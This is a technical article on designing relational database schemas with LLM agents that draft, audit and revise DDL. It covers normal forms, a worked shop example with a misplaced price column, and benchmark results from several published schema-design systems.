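# Designing database schemas with LLM agents that generate, criticise and revise

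## What a schema must get right, and what the loop consists of

A relational database stores information in tables, and its schema defines their columns, the keys that identify rows and link tables to each other, and the constraints that stored values must satisfy. Designers write schemas in data definition language (DDL), the part of the database language SQL that creates tables. Large language models (LLMs) write SQL readily, so a designer can give a model a plain-language description of a business and get a schema back. One model call can produce the whole schema without review, which is called a single pass, or several calls can divide the work of drafting, criticising and revising it. Judging either approach requires criteria for a correct schema, and most of the vocabulary for these dates from the 1970s.

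### Tables, keys and dependencies

In 1970 E. F. Codd of IBM proposed, in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, treating stored data as mathematical relations, which are sets of distinct rows in no particular order. A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose values uniquely identify each row. A foreign key is a column that refers to a row in some table, usually another one, by holding that row's primary-key value. Database software enforces both. According to the *Constraints* page of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, primary-key values must be unique and non-empty, and a foreign key can make it impossible to enter an order for a product that does not exist.

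In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) benchmark schema design by language models, scoring five parts of a schema separately: tables, columns, data types (including whether a column may be empty), keys, and foreign keys. They also warn that written requirements often leave structure unstated and can admit several valid designs, so a schema can differ from an expert's and still be right.

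The DDL shows all five parts directly. A schema also rests on business rules called functional dependencies, which the DDL records only indirectly, through its choice of keys. *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory* (Kent, 1983) defines Y as dependent on X, written X → Y, if it would be invalid for two records to have the same X-value but different Y-values. This rule covers every row the database may ever hold, so the current rows can refute a dependency but cannot establish one. Loyola University Chicago's course notes, *Normalization*, accordingly treat dependencies as constraints that users and database administrators supply. Inconsistent data can also hide a rule that any designer would recognise, as in one of Kent's examples, where the same address appears as "123 Main St., New York" and "123 Main Street, NYC".

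Take a shop that records six columns. Its requirements include one rule about money: prices change, and the shop must keep the price agreed at the time of order. Two of its rows look like this:

| order_id | product_id | customer_id | customer_city | quantity | unit_price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P7 | C1 | Leeds | 2 | 10.00 |
| 2 | P7 | C2 | York | 1 | 12.00 |

Three dependencies hold in this shop:

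- order_id → customer_id (one customer places each order)
- customer_id → customer_city (the shop keeps one city per customer)
- {order_id, product_id} → quantity, unit_price (each product in an order has one quantity and one agreed price)

Together they make {order_id, product_id} the key of the six-column table, since those two values fix all the rest.

### Normal forms and lossless splits

Nothing stops the shop from keeping everything in that one wide table, but it would pay for the convenience. A customer's city would appear again on every line of every order. When the customer moved, someone would have to change all those rows, and one missed row would leave the database contradicting itself. A new customer who had not yet ordered would have no row at all. Normal forms are graded standards for removing this kind of redundancy:

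- **First normal form (1NF)** requires a single value in each cell. A product_id cell containing "P7, P9" breaks it.
- **Second normal form (2NF)** forbids a non-key column that depends on only part of a key. The wide table breaks it, because customer_id depends on order_id alone.
- **Third normal form (3NF)** also forbids a non-key column that depends on another non-key column. A table of order_id, customer_id and customer_city breaks it, because the city depends on the customer.
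- **Boyce–Codd normal form (BCNF)** requires that in every non-trivial dependency X → Y, X is a superkey, meaning a set of columns that determines the whole row.

Kent summarises the second and third normal forms by saying that a non-key field must provide a fact about "the key, the whole key, and nothing but the key". The step from 3NF to BCNF is smaller. According to Yang (2024) in *Relational Database Design*, 3NF allows a dependency if the column on its right-hand side belongs to some key, and BCNF makes no such exception. Suppose that one warehouse picker fills each order line and that every picker handles a single product. A table of order_id, product_id and picker then contains the dependency picker → product_id. 3NF allows this because product_id is part of a key. BCNF forbids it because the table repeats each picker's product on every line that the picker fills.

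Kent's guide also covers the fourth and fifth normal forms, which deal with facts that take several values at once, such as an employee's skills and languages. Kent notes that splitting tables makes updates safer but some retrievals slower, and that designers don't have to normalise fully when performance matters more.

Repairing a violation means splitting a table, and a careless split destroys information. A split has a lossless join if joining the new tables always gives back exactly the original rows. The name can be confusing at first, because joining the tables after a bad split typically produces extra rows. In an example from a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, the departments Physics and Astronomy both appear beside a project called Comet, and the split leaves the project as the only column the two new tables share. Joining them pairs every Comet entry in one table with both departments,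 so nobody can tell which pairings were real. According to the lecture slides for Virginia Tech's *Introduction to Database Management Systems*, a split into two tables has a lossless join if the shared columns form a superkey of at least one of the new tables.

For the shop, these rules lead to three tables:

```sql
CREATE TABLE Customer (
  customer_id   text PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_city text NOT NULL
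);
CREATE TABLE Orders (
  order_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id text NOT NULL REFERENCES Customer
);
CREATE TABLE OrderLine (
  order_id   integer REFERENCES Orders,
  product_id text,
  quantity   integer NOT NULL,
  unit_price numeric NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (order_id, product_id)
);
```

The three tables are Orders(order_id, customer_id), Customer(customer_id, customer_city) and OrderLine(order_id, product_id, quantity, unit_price). Each non-key column is now a fact about the whole key of its own table. OrderLine joins Orders on the key of Orders, and Orders joins Customer on the key of Customer, so the joins recover the six original columns intact.

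### The tempting error

This shop's rule about past prices makes one common design unsuitable. A designer who treats price as a fact about a product assumes a fourth dependency, product_id → unit_price, and moves the price into its own table, Product(product_id, unit_price), leaving OrderLine with order_id, product_id and quantity. PostgreSQL's manual uses a similar design to illustrate foreign keys, with a products table that includes the price and an order_items table that has a quantity but no price. The design works there because the manual's example has no rule about past prices.

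Follow the two sample rows through the wrong design. When order 1 arrives, Product receives the row (P7, 10.00). When order 2 arrives the price is 12.00, and Product cannot take a second row for P7 because product_id is its key. The application therefore overwrites the old price:

| product_id | unit_price |
|---|---|
| P7 | 12.00 |

Order 1 was for two units, and the database now calculates its total as 24.00, although the customer agreed to 20.00. No query can recover the fact that order 1 fixed the price of P7 at 10.00. The DDL runs without warning, every foreign key points at a real row, and all the totals are correct until the first price change.

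More normalisation would not help either. If unit_price depended only on the product, as assumed, storing it in OrderLine would violate 2NF, because it would depend on part of the key. The rules would therefore favour the wrong design. The error is in the assumption, which can be reliably checked only against the requirements. The sample rows also refute it, because P7 appears at two prices, but a sample taken before the first price change would have been consistent with it.

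Compare the treatment of customer_city. If customer C1 moves from Leeds to Hull, the sound design will show order 1 beside Hull, and the old city disappears just as the old price did. That is acceptable only because nobody asked the shop to remember where its customers used to live. Had the requirements called for the city at the time of order, customer_city would belong in Orders. Price and city behave in the same way in the data, and they end up in different places because of one sentence in the requirements. (A Product table is no mistake in itself, either. A shop that wants a current list price can keep one there, as a separate fact under a separate name, and still store the agreed price on the order line.)

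### Agents, critics and judges

An LLM takes in a prompt and produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) found that the terminology for systems built on LLMs has not converged. Some authors reserve the word "agent" for systems that use tools, others for systems that plan or that control what happens next. The paper adopts a minimal definition, in which an agent is a prompt-and-response component of a system, with or without tools. A tool is a function that the model can request by writing a call; the surrounding software executes the call and may include the result in the next prompt. In schema design, the obvious tool is a database that tries to run the DDL and returns any error.

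Under this definition, an agent is defined by its prompt, and the model behind it is in principle interchangeable. Two agents may therefore be the same model with different instructions. *Self-Refine* (2023), an early and influential version of the review loop, used a single model to generate an output, give feedback on it and revise it, with no additional training. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematical reasoning, its results beat one-step generation by about 20 percentage points on average, as judged by human raters and automatic metrics. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not test database design.

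The arrangement has several names. The architecture guide Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* lists it as the "generator and critic pattern", in which the critic checks an output against criteria set beforehand and then approves it, rejects it or returns it with feedback. For a schema, a generator-critic loop has five steps:

1. **Requirements.** The builder supplies a description of the business, with sample rows if there are any. For the shop this includes the rule about agreed prices.
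2. **Draft.** One agent, the architect, turns the requirements into DDL. A single pass ends at this point.
3. **Audit.** A second agent, the auditor, compares the draft with the requirements and lists defects. A useful objection to the wrong design would name the column, the rule it breaks and a case that proves it: unit_price in Product, the rule on agreed prices, orders 1 and 2.
4. **Revision.** A third agent, the refiner, changes the schema to meet the objections, here by moving unit_price back to OrderLine.
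5. **Decision.** A rule, a model or a person decides which objections stand and whether to accept the schema, send it back to step 3 or give up. This is adjudication.

The last step often gets less care than it needs. A short program in Anthropic's published code example *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) runs the same cycle with two prompts, stops only when the evaluating model writes the word PASS, and sets no limit on the number of rounds. Google Cloud warns that a loop without a properly defined exit condition can run indefinitely, and that each iteration adds latency and cost.

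A review can also add unrequested restrictions to a draft that already works, as it did in Anthropic's sample run. The task was to write a stack, a simple data structure, with three fast operations. The evaluating model's feedback described the core algorithm as correct and efficient but withheld the PASS and included, among other things, a request to handle "invalid input types". The revised code then rejected everything except integers, which the task had not required. In a schema, an unrequested rule such as one price per product can do real damage.

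A model that scores, compares or approves outputs is acting as an LLM-as-a-judge, a term from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). One of the paper's prompts gives the judge a reference answer and tells it to compare the assistant's answer with that before rating it from 1 to 10. An auditor in a live schema project has no reference schema, since the loop would be unnecessary if one existed. It has only the requirements, the draft and its model's own knowledge. Some loops hand part of the job to checks that ordinary code runs and no model can overrule. In the normalisation system from *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three agents extract dependencies, plan how to split the tables and write the DDL. Code then verifies the result, and a failure triggers up to two rounds of repair.

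A builder considering such a loop needs to find out two things. The first is whether review catches errors like the misplaced price. Measuring this requires both the catch rate (the share of defective schemas that the auditor rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound schemas that it rejects), because an auditor that rejected every schema would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

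The second is whether the loop's approval can be trusted, which consistent verdicts don't establish. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of judge models, found two judges in production use that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. A check written in code doesn't establish it either if the check starts from wrong premises. The verifier that Koh and colleagues built tests a schema against the dependencies the model itself extracted, so if those include product_id → unit_price, the shop's wrong design can pass.

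## What a single generation pass gets right and wrong

A loop justifies its extra calls only if it removes errors that a single pass makes, which requires a critic that can detect them. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 show what those errors look like. In SchemaBridge, which Chakrabarti and colleagues released in November, a model reads a description of a system and writes the whole schema. In DNBench, which Koh and colleagues released in September, a model receives a table and has to split it correctly, or leave it unchanged if nothing is wrong with it.

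### Building from written requirements

SchemaBridge contains 902 schemas from three collections. RSchema supplies 518, with 4.7 tables on average. SchemaBench supplies 239 from open-source applications and public design repositories, with 11 tables on average. The other 145 are large enterprise schemas without requirements, so they are excluded from the design test. Five of the benchmark's six models design schemas: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

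Code then compares each schema with a reference, element by element. Precision (P) is the share of the model's elements that appear in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's elements that the model produced, and the F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which runs from 0 to 1. A table counts as correct if its name matches, ignoring case, spaces, underscores and hyphens. A column counts if both its own name and its table's name match. A data type counts only if the schemas also agree on whether the column allows null values. A foreign key counts only if the referring table and columns and the referenced table and columns all match.

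On RSchema, the two proprietary models reach an F1 of about 0.60 for tables but only 0.20 to 0.23 for foreign keys. On SchemaBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does best, with 0.53 for tables and 0.263 for foreign keys, the highest foreign-key score on either collection. Scores for data types are about as low as those for foreign keys. The small open-weight models score almost as well as the proprietary ones on RSchema's tables (0.55 to 0.57) but fall well behind on SchemaBench, where they score 0.11 to 0.19 for columns, compared with Sonnet's 0.36.

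Few-shot prompts, which include worked examples of finished designs, helped a little. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried them on the three open-weight models, and Llama-3.1-8B's foreign-key score rose from 0.086 with a one-shot prompt to 0.146. Telling the model to reason step by step first, still with the one-shot prompt, lowered the score from 0.086 to 0.020. Worked examples don't require a second model call, so they are worth trying before adding a critic.

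### What the requirements leave out

SchemaBridge also includes a test in the opposite direction, in which one model describes an existing schema in prose and another rebuilds the schema from that prose alone. When GPT-5.4-mini summarised each SchemaBench schema in one short paragraph, the rebuilt foreign keys scored 0.228. When it was prompted to be exhaustive and to mention every key and foreign key, they scored 0.909. GPT-4o-mini rebuilt the schemas both times. Both sets of descriptions were written from finished schemas, not from ordinary requirements.

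The paper's other results do allow that comparison. Two of the models built the same 239 SchemaBench schemas twice, using the same prompt template, once from the requirements supplied with the collection and once from GPT-5.4-mini's exhaustive descriptions. Only the input text changed:

| Builder | Input | Tables | Columns | Types and empty values | Keys | Foreign keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
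| GPT-5.4-mini | Requirements | 0.465 | 0.245 | 0.159 | 0.255 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Exhaustive description | 0.961 | 0.921 | 0.745 | 0.951 | 0.934 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Requirements | 0.530 | 0.358 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.263 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exhaustive description | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.957 | 0.930 |

Both models can write correct foreign keys when the text specifies them, and most of the shortfall in the design test comes from what the text leaves out. Some of that shortfall is only a difference in naming. An exhaustive description includes the reference schema's exact table and column names, and strict matching rewards using them, though a real client might not care.

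The remaining errors come from information missing from the requirements. *SchemaAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the RSchema collection and reports that its requirement texts average 164 words. Its schemas average nearly 23 columns, plus their types, keys and links, so the texts have to leave a lot out. One text describes a warehousing company that employs loaders and records the warehouse number, "loader information", cargo name, quantity and time for each inbound or outbound task. It doesn't say whether two loaders can share a task. If they can, the schema needs a separate table linking tasks to loaders. If not, one column in the task table is enough.

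An auditor reading the same text can help by noticing that the question is open, but it can't answer the question because only the client knows the answer. If the auditor picks an answer anyway, it replaces the architect's guess with its own.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested how well a model can guess missing parts of a schema by hiding one kind of element in finished schemas and having GPT-4o-mini restore it. The model recovered 69% of the hidden foreign keys when the visible part of the schema held a clue, such as a telling column name, and 29% when it didn't. They warn that a plausible relationship may not be the intended one, and that the experiment can't separate reasoning from learned design habits. An auditor therefore has a fair chance of spotting a missing link suggested by a column name such as customer_id, but much less chance of spotting a rule that nobody wrote down, such as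 the shop's rule on agreed prices if the client had forgotten to mention it. The remedy for unwritten rules is to ask the client, preferably before anyone drafts anything.

### Splitting tables that need it, and tables that don't

DNBench covers a narrower skill, normalisation, and controls the information available to the model. Koh and colleagues took 295 real databases from two public collections and deliberately damaged their schemas. Their code breaks up primary keys to violate 2NF, adds dependent columns to violate 3NF and adds alternative keys to violate BCNF. It inserts the BCNF violation first and works down to 1NF, because in the other order a new defect could erase an earlier one. Because the researchers introduced the defects themselves, they know how to repair them. Three database experts audited the resulting 3,275 samples, one in five of which contains no violation.

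Three parts make up the score:

Score = Semantic × √(Structural × Logical)

The semantic score is 1 if the split has a lossless join and 0 if it loses information. The structural score averages three comparisons with the reference, for columns, primary keys and foreign keys. The logical score averages an F1 score for naming the violated normal forms and a rating of the schema and its explanation by a judge model, gpt-oss-20b.

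Suppose a lossless split scores 0.96 for columns, 0.67 for primary keys and 0.25 for foreign keys. Structural is the mean, 0.63. If the model names the violations with an F1 of 0.68 and the judge gives it 0.26, Logical is 0.47. The score is then 1 × √(0.63 × 0.47), or about 0.54. These inputs are close to the averages of Qwen3-30B, the best of the four models on DNBench's hardest setting. Only 51% of that model's splits were lossless, however, and its reported average on the setting is 0.270, about half of 0.54. Lossy splits therefore cost it roughly half its marks. (The reference answers themselves score 0.99, so a low result isn't an artefact of an unreachable scale.)

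Each model received a single prompt, in three settings. The average score was 0.341 when the prompt listed the functional dependencies and the model had to fix only the first violation, and 0.338 when it had to fix every violation. The average fell to 0.205 when the prompt replaced the formal dependencies with sample rows and business rules in plain language. The models evidently had more trouble working out which columns determine which than applying several normalisation rules at once.

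A critique loop has a better chance of fixing this failure than of filling the gaps in SchemaBridge's requirements, because the rules and rows are in the prompt and a critic can check a proposed dependency against them. For example, if the prompt includes "the shop keeps the price agreed at the time of order" and the model still outputs product_id → unit_price, a second reading could catch the error.

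In the hardest setting, the models did well on columns, with an average F1 of 0.92, but averaged only 0.63 on primary keys and 0.19 on foreign keys. Even Koh and colleagues' multi-agent system raised the foreign key score to only about 0.30. Tables whose only flaw was a BCNF violation were the hardest category, averaging 0.110 overall.

The models also made repairs where none were needed. Koh and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B split 57% of the tables that were already sound and left fewer than 1% of the defective ones unsplit. A critic running on the same model may well share this bias towards splitting and flag sound tables as defective.

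### Several right answers to one requirement

Both benchmarks compare schemas with references, so they can give a valid alternative a lower score. If the shop's Orders table is renamed Purchases and nothing else changes, two of the three table names still match, so the table F1 is 0.67. One of the shop's two foreign keys refers from the renamed table and the other refers to it, so neither matches under SchemaBridge's rules. The foreign-key F1 is therefore 0, even though the design works exactly as before. Part of the gap between table and foreign-key scores comes from the scoring method, because a foreign key contains more names that must match.

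Scores are much higher under more lenient matching. On RSchema, Wang and colleagues accept a table name if it is a synonym of the reference name, if a language model judges it close in meaning, or if the two names share a long enough run of letters. Under those rules GPT-4o, an older model, reaches a table F1 of 85% with a one-shot prompt, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 get about 60% under SchemaBridge's stricter scoring. The prompts and samples also differ, so the 25-point gap can't all be attributed to matching, but GPT-4o is unlikely to be the better designer. Even with lenient matching, only 5.6% of GPT-4o's schemas agreed with the reference in every part.

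Designs that meet the same requirement can also differ in structure, which is a harder problem than different names. The warehouse company could have one task table with a direction column, or separate tables for inbound and outbound tasks. When RSchema's human annotators disagreed about a sample, Wang and colleagues had them discuss it until they agreed, and the reference records the design they agreed on.

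SchemaBridge counts a table or column as a "hallucination" if the reference schema lacks it. By that measure, about 60% of GPT-5.4-mini's output on RSchema was hallucinated, averaged over tables, columns, keys and foreign keys. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this disagreement with the reference, not proof of error. DNBench is fairer in one respect, because its lossless-join test accepts any split that preserves the data, but its structural score still compares the result with a single target.

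The best design can also depend on the questions people will ask of the database. Kohita (2025), in *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation*, stored the same data at several levels of normalisation and had eight models write SQL to answer questions about it. In the simplest synthetic test, every model answered every question correctly from one flat table. With the data in 3NF and no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell to between 0.21 and 0.26, mostly because the models chose the wrong kind of join or started from the wrong table.

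Real data about academic papers reversed the result. Normalised schemas beat the denormalised one by about 0.30 on questions that needed counts or other aggregates, and by 0.13 on simple retrieval. The denormalised tables repeated some facts, and the models counted the repeats. Kohita used real data from only one domain and tested reading, not updating, so its results don't establish which design is better in general. They do show that a flat table can suit one workload and be a poor choice for another. RSchema's guidelines require every reference schema to be in 3NF, so a deliberately flat design would lose marks there whatever the workload. An auditor that always requires 3NF would make the same mistake, unless the requirements mention the expected queries and its prompt tells it to consider them.

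### A stronger model and a human checklist

Human evaluators with a checklist can give credit to a design that matches no reference design. In May 2026, Félix, Nogueira and colleagues used this method in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* to test GPT-5.1, which is stronger than most models in the two benchmarks, and the open-weight Qwen-3. They wrote three requirement documents of increasing complexity about people entering a hospital. Evaluators marked each design on 26 yes-or-no items, such as whether all required relationships were present and whether the names were clear.

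With direct instructions and one example, GPT-5.1 met 47% of the items, at a cost of about three cents per schema. It did well on clarity (73%) and badly on completeness (33%), so a readable schema can evidently leave out much of what the client asked for. Qwen-3 also met 47% overall, but only 7% of the completeness items. When prompted to work through five reasoning steps in the same call, GPT-5.1 met 59% of all items but only 27% of the completeness items. That drop in completeness is a single judgement out of 15, since the study applied five completeness items to each of three documents. None of the differences in the study was statistically significant.

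The individual errors are more informative than the percentages. In one design, GPT-5.1 linked each visitor's access record to a department and also directly to a hospital. Every department already belongs to one hospital, so the second link is redundant and lets the database record a visit to hospital A in a department of hospital B. Elsewhere the model allowed one employee to have several physician records, although the requirement was only that a person may hold more than one role. It also added an unrequested table of roles. A critic could object to all three using only the requirements and the draft.

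Every model in these studies is weaker than the best models of late 2026, and most are small or open-weight, so the scores probably understate what a current model can do in one pass. Better models should misread fewer of the rules they are given, though size alone doesn't guarantee this. When Koh and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with a single prompt that included no dependencies or examples, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.249 and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.163. A stronger model may also guess unstated rules correctly more often, because many businesses follow the same conventions, but it can't know whether this particular warehouse lets two loaders share a task.

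## Dividing the work between architect, auditor and refiner

Anyone who compares GPT-5.1's hospital design with its requirements can see the redundant link. A second model call can make that comparison only if it receives both texts, and its objection achieves nothing unless a further call acts on it. A builder therefore has to decide what each role receives, what it must return and what it may not do. The division in this table combines features of several published systems, none of which uses all of them:

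| Role | Receives | Must return | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | Numbered requirements, sample rows, name of the target database | DDL; the dependencies it assumed, each with the requirement behind it; questions that the requirements leave open | Settle an open question without listing it |
| Auditor | The same requirements and rows, the DDL, the list of dependencies | Findings, or an explicit statement that there are none; questions for the client | Rewrite the schema or add requirements |
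| Refiner | Requirements, rows, current DDL, findings | A reply to every finding; revised DDL | Change anything that no finding covers, or approve the result |

The architect's list of dependencies takes little work to produce and exposes many errors. For the shop's wrong design, it would include product_id → unit_price with no requirement beside it, and the missing requirement is easier to spot than a misplaced column in the DDL.

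The ban on rewriting is less obvious, because some systems let the critic make the repair. In *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), a critique agent explains the flaws in a database query and supplies a corrected query in the same reply. This saves a model call, and a bad query is easy to replace. In a schema loop, the same arrangement would put a mistaken objection into the DDL before anyone could contest it.

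### What a finding should contain

A finding needs enough detail for someone else to check it. Five fields are enough:

- **Requirement:** the exact words that the schema violates, with their number.
- **Table and column:** where the defect is.
- **Defect:** what goes wrong, in one sentence.
- **Evidence:** the rows, or the sequence of events, that would make it go wrong.
- **Severity:** critical if the database can't correctly store something that a requirement calls for, moderate if it accepts data that a requirement rules out, and minor for anything else, such as an unclear name.

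Ordinary code can search the requirements for the words the auditor quotes and reject a finding that misquotes them. It can't check whether the quotation supports the objection, but a refiner or a person can judge that quickly by reading the two side by side. If the auditor suspects a defect but can't find a sentence to quote, it should return a question for the client, such as whether two loaders can share a warehouse task.

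The verifier that Félix and colleagues tested in their hospital study returns a different set of fields: the issue, its impact, a suggested fix and a confidence rating. It receives the original requirement but doesn't have to quote it. Its prompt sets six criteria:

1. Every table has exactly one primary key.
2. Foreign keys point to real tables and columns.
3. The number of rows allowed on each side of a relationship fits the requirement.
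4. The schema covers every entity that the requirement mentions.
5. Columns are complete and have suitable types.
6. Many-to-many relationships have linking tables.

The shop's wrong design could pass all six, because a unit_price column exists and has the right type. An auditor's checklist therefore also needs to cover which stored values can change and whether any requirement calls for the old values.

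### One round on the shop's schema

The shop's requirements, numbered for the auditor, are:

1. One customer places each order.
2. The shop keeps one city per customer.
3. Each product in an order has one quantity.
4. Prices change, and the shop must keep the price agreed at the time of order.

Suppose the architect gets Customer and Orders right but treats price as a fact about the product:

```sql
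CREATE TABLE Product (
  product_id text PRIMARY KEY,
  unit_price numeric NOT NULL
);
CREATE TABLE OrderLine (
  order_id   integer REFERENCES Orders,
  product_id text REFERENCES Product,
  quantity   integer NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (order_id, product_id)
);
```

The auditor returns two findings, one sound and one mistaken:

| Field | Finding 1 | Finding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 4: "the shop must keep the price agreed at the time of order" | 2: "The shop keeps one city per customer" |
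| Table and column | Product.unit_price | Customer.customer_city |
| Defect | A new price overwrites the price agreed on earlier orders | A new city overwrites the city on earlier orders |
| Evidence | P7 costs 10.00 in order 1 and 12.00 in order 2, but Product can hold only one row for P7, so order 1 would total 24.00 instead of 20.00 | If C1 moves from Leeds to Hull, order 1 will appear beside Hull |
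| Severity | Critical | Critical |

It also returns a question for the client: does the shop want to store a current list price for each product?

Both findings describe the database's behaviour accurately, and both carry the highest severity. Only the first, however, quotes a requirement that calls for the old value. The refiner answers each finding separately:

| Finding | Reply | Reason | Change made |
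|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | Each order line needs its own agreed price | unit_price moves from Product to OrderLine |
| 2 | Contested | No requirement calls for the city at the time of order | None |

On a database that holds no rows yet, the change takes two statements:

```sql
ALTER TABLE OrderLine ADD COLUMN unit_price numeric NOT NULL;
ALTER TABLE Product DROP COLUMN unit_price;
```

Product now has only one column, product_id, but the table still stops an order line from naming a product that doesn't exist, and it could hold a list price if the client wants one. Removing the table would go beyond the finding. The revised schema then returns to the auditor, which can reuse its evidence as a test by storing both sample rows and confirming that order 1 totals 20.00 and order 2 totals 12.00. Someone still has to adjudicate finding 2.

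The sample rows made the first finding easy to prove, but the auditor could also have supported it by describing a hypothetical price rise and quoting the same requirement. An auditor given only the DDL would have had nothing to object to.

### From open conversation to fixed routes

Early systems gave the roles much more freedom. *Towards Agentic Schema Refinement* (Rissaki, Vasiloglou and colleagues, 2024) describes free-form conversations between three GPT-4 agents. An analyst wrote queries against an existing database and broke them into views, which are stored queries that users can treat as tables. A critic proposed improvements, and a verifier ran the views in a database engine. Each session covered one connected group of tables, and the agents kept a history of earlier sessions to avoid duplicating views. On a demonstration database with 61 tables and a median of 28 columns per table,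 a few hours of conversation produced 1,146 views with a median of three columns. The views leave the original tables unchanged, so a poor one does little harm and is easier to undo than a poor definition of a table that already holds data.

SchemaAgent, which Wang and colleagues built to design new schemas, also began as a group chat. They found that the order of speakers could easily get out of control, so they gave each role a list of the roles that may speak after it. A normal run goes through six roles:

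1. The **product manager** turns the client's text into a requirements report.
2. The **conceptual model designer** lists the entities to store and the relationships between them.
3. The **conceptual model reviewer** checks that list.
4. The **logical model designer** works out dependencies and builds tables in third normal form, with code tools for finding keys and splitting tables.
5. The **QA engineer** writes ten sets of test operations in plain language, such as inserting a loader or updating a quantity.
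6. The **test executor** judges whether the schema supports those operations and reports to the product manager, who accepts or rejects the result.

The conceptual designer and its reviewer talk in a nested group that the other agents can't see. On average, the designer sent the reviewer about 1.5 messages per case and received about 0.5 in reply. Errors found later go back to the role responsible for them. If the logical designer finds an entity without a primary key, for example, it must stop and return the problem to the conceptual designer. When an agent names no next speaker, a separate model that administers the chat picks one.

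The reviewer and test executor do less testing than their titles suggest, because neither runs any code. The reviewer's criteria are written in pseudocode (informal program text), and the model predicts what the program would print. The test executor reads the tests and the schema and outputs a judgement.

Wang and colleagues published a complete run on the warehouse example, and the resulting schema has a serious defect. The client wanted records of inbound and outbound tasks. The conceptual model kept the two separate, and the reviewer approved it. The logical designer then merged them into one Task table with columns for warehouse, loader, cargo, quantity and time, but not direction. Unless staff enter outbound quantities as negative numbers, the company can't tell goods that arrived from goods that left. The test executor and the product manager both accepted this schema, although one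 of the tests inserted an inbound task. The dedicated reviewer checked only the conceptual model, so it couldn't catch an error made in the next step.

### Two roles, or four stages

*Database Normalization via Dual-LLM Self-Refinement* (Jo, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes Miffie, a normalisation system that uses only two models. GPT-4 rewrites the client's schema, and o1-mini passes or fails the result on each of the first three normal forms. A schema that fails one form also fails every higher form. The feedback includes an explanation of the defect and a way to fix it, such as splitting a particular table. GPT-4 then revises its own schema, so it acts as both architect and refiner.

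The loop stops when o1-mini approves the schema or after three attempts. Jo and colleagues chose that limit after a trial that allowed up to 20 attempts, in which most cases finished within three and none needed more than six. The model generally struggled to fix defects that remained after the third attempt. Miffie's verifier checks for violations of normal forms, so it would not catch the shop's wrong design, which violates none of them.

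MARS, the multi-agent system from Koh and colleagues, does much of its criticism before drafting the schema. Its evidence agent sorts possible dependencies into reliable, hypothetical and rejected groups. Given the shop's two sample rows, it should reject product_id → unit_price. A diagnosis agent then identifies the violated normal forms and plans the splits one at a time, and a generator turns the plan into DDL. The diagnosis agent can also report having too little evidence, separately from finding no violation. An auditor needs the same option, because otherwise "nothing found" could mean either that the schema is sound or that there was too little evidence to judge it.

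The code that verifies the DDL reports each failure without suggesting a fix, whereas Miffie's verifier gives instructions. A suggested fix can help a weaker refiner, but it can also lead the refiner to repair a real defect badly. Keeping the defect and any suggested fix in separate fields lets the refiner accept the defect report but reject the fix.

MARS chooses which agent to restart based on the type of failure. A dependency that conflicts with the sample rows goes back to the evidence agent, a planning error goes to the diagnosis agent, and faulty DDL goes to the generator. The restarted agent receives its earlier output and the verifier's findings, and every later stage then runs again. MARS allows at most two repair rounds.

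Even a detailed role prompt can contradict itself. Under the evidence agent's instructions, a dependency with too few repeated values in the sample is never reliable, "even when it looks semantically natural". A few lines later, the same instructions allow a dependency to be called reliable if the meaning of the columns strongly supports it. In the shop's sample each order appears only once, so the agent could classify order_id → customer_id as either reliable or unreliable. Builders should test a role prompt on a few cases like this before attributing inconsistent results to the model.

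### Separate loops for requirements and data

*Schematize* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the related task of choosing which fields a model should extract from court rulings for a legal study. The researcher first answers questions about scope, level of detail and planned analysis. An agent then drafts the list of fields, and two loops revise it.

In the first loop, a critic scores the draft for coverage of the research problem, clarity, suitable types and ease of extraction, and a refiner revises it. The agents that write and revise the draft see no court documents in this loop, which keeps them from fitting the fields to a few examples. In the second loop, one agent tests the fields against real rulings, another merges the comments from different documents, and a third revises the draft. Sawczyn and colleagues got their best results with two to three rounds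 of the first loop and two to four of the second, each of which used one ruling.

A database builder can borrow this order: audit the schema against the requirements first, then load sample rows. Sample rows would expose a missing column that the requirements only implied, while the earlier audit protects rules that the sample happens not to show. The minimum number of rounds is harder to justify for a database. If the first audit finds nothing wrong with a sound schema, a compulsory revision can only leave it alone or make it worse. (The opening questions seem to be worth copying too, since removing them hurt the system more than removing either loop.)

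### When one agent improves and grades

An agent that revises a schema can easily end up approving it too. *Generate Complete Database Schemas with Claude for SQL Databases*, a template for the workflow-automation tool n8n, uses four agents. An architect designs the schema, and a reviewer comments on it, rating severity from low to critical. An optimizer then "adds advanced features and scores the design" from 0 to 100, and a fourth agent writes the SQL. If the score is below a B, the workflow starts again with the earlier feedback, up to three times. A run typically takes 60 to 90 seconds and costs 15 to 30 cents.

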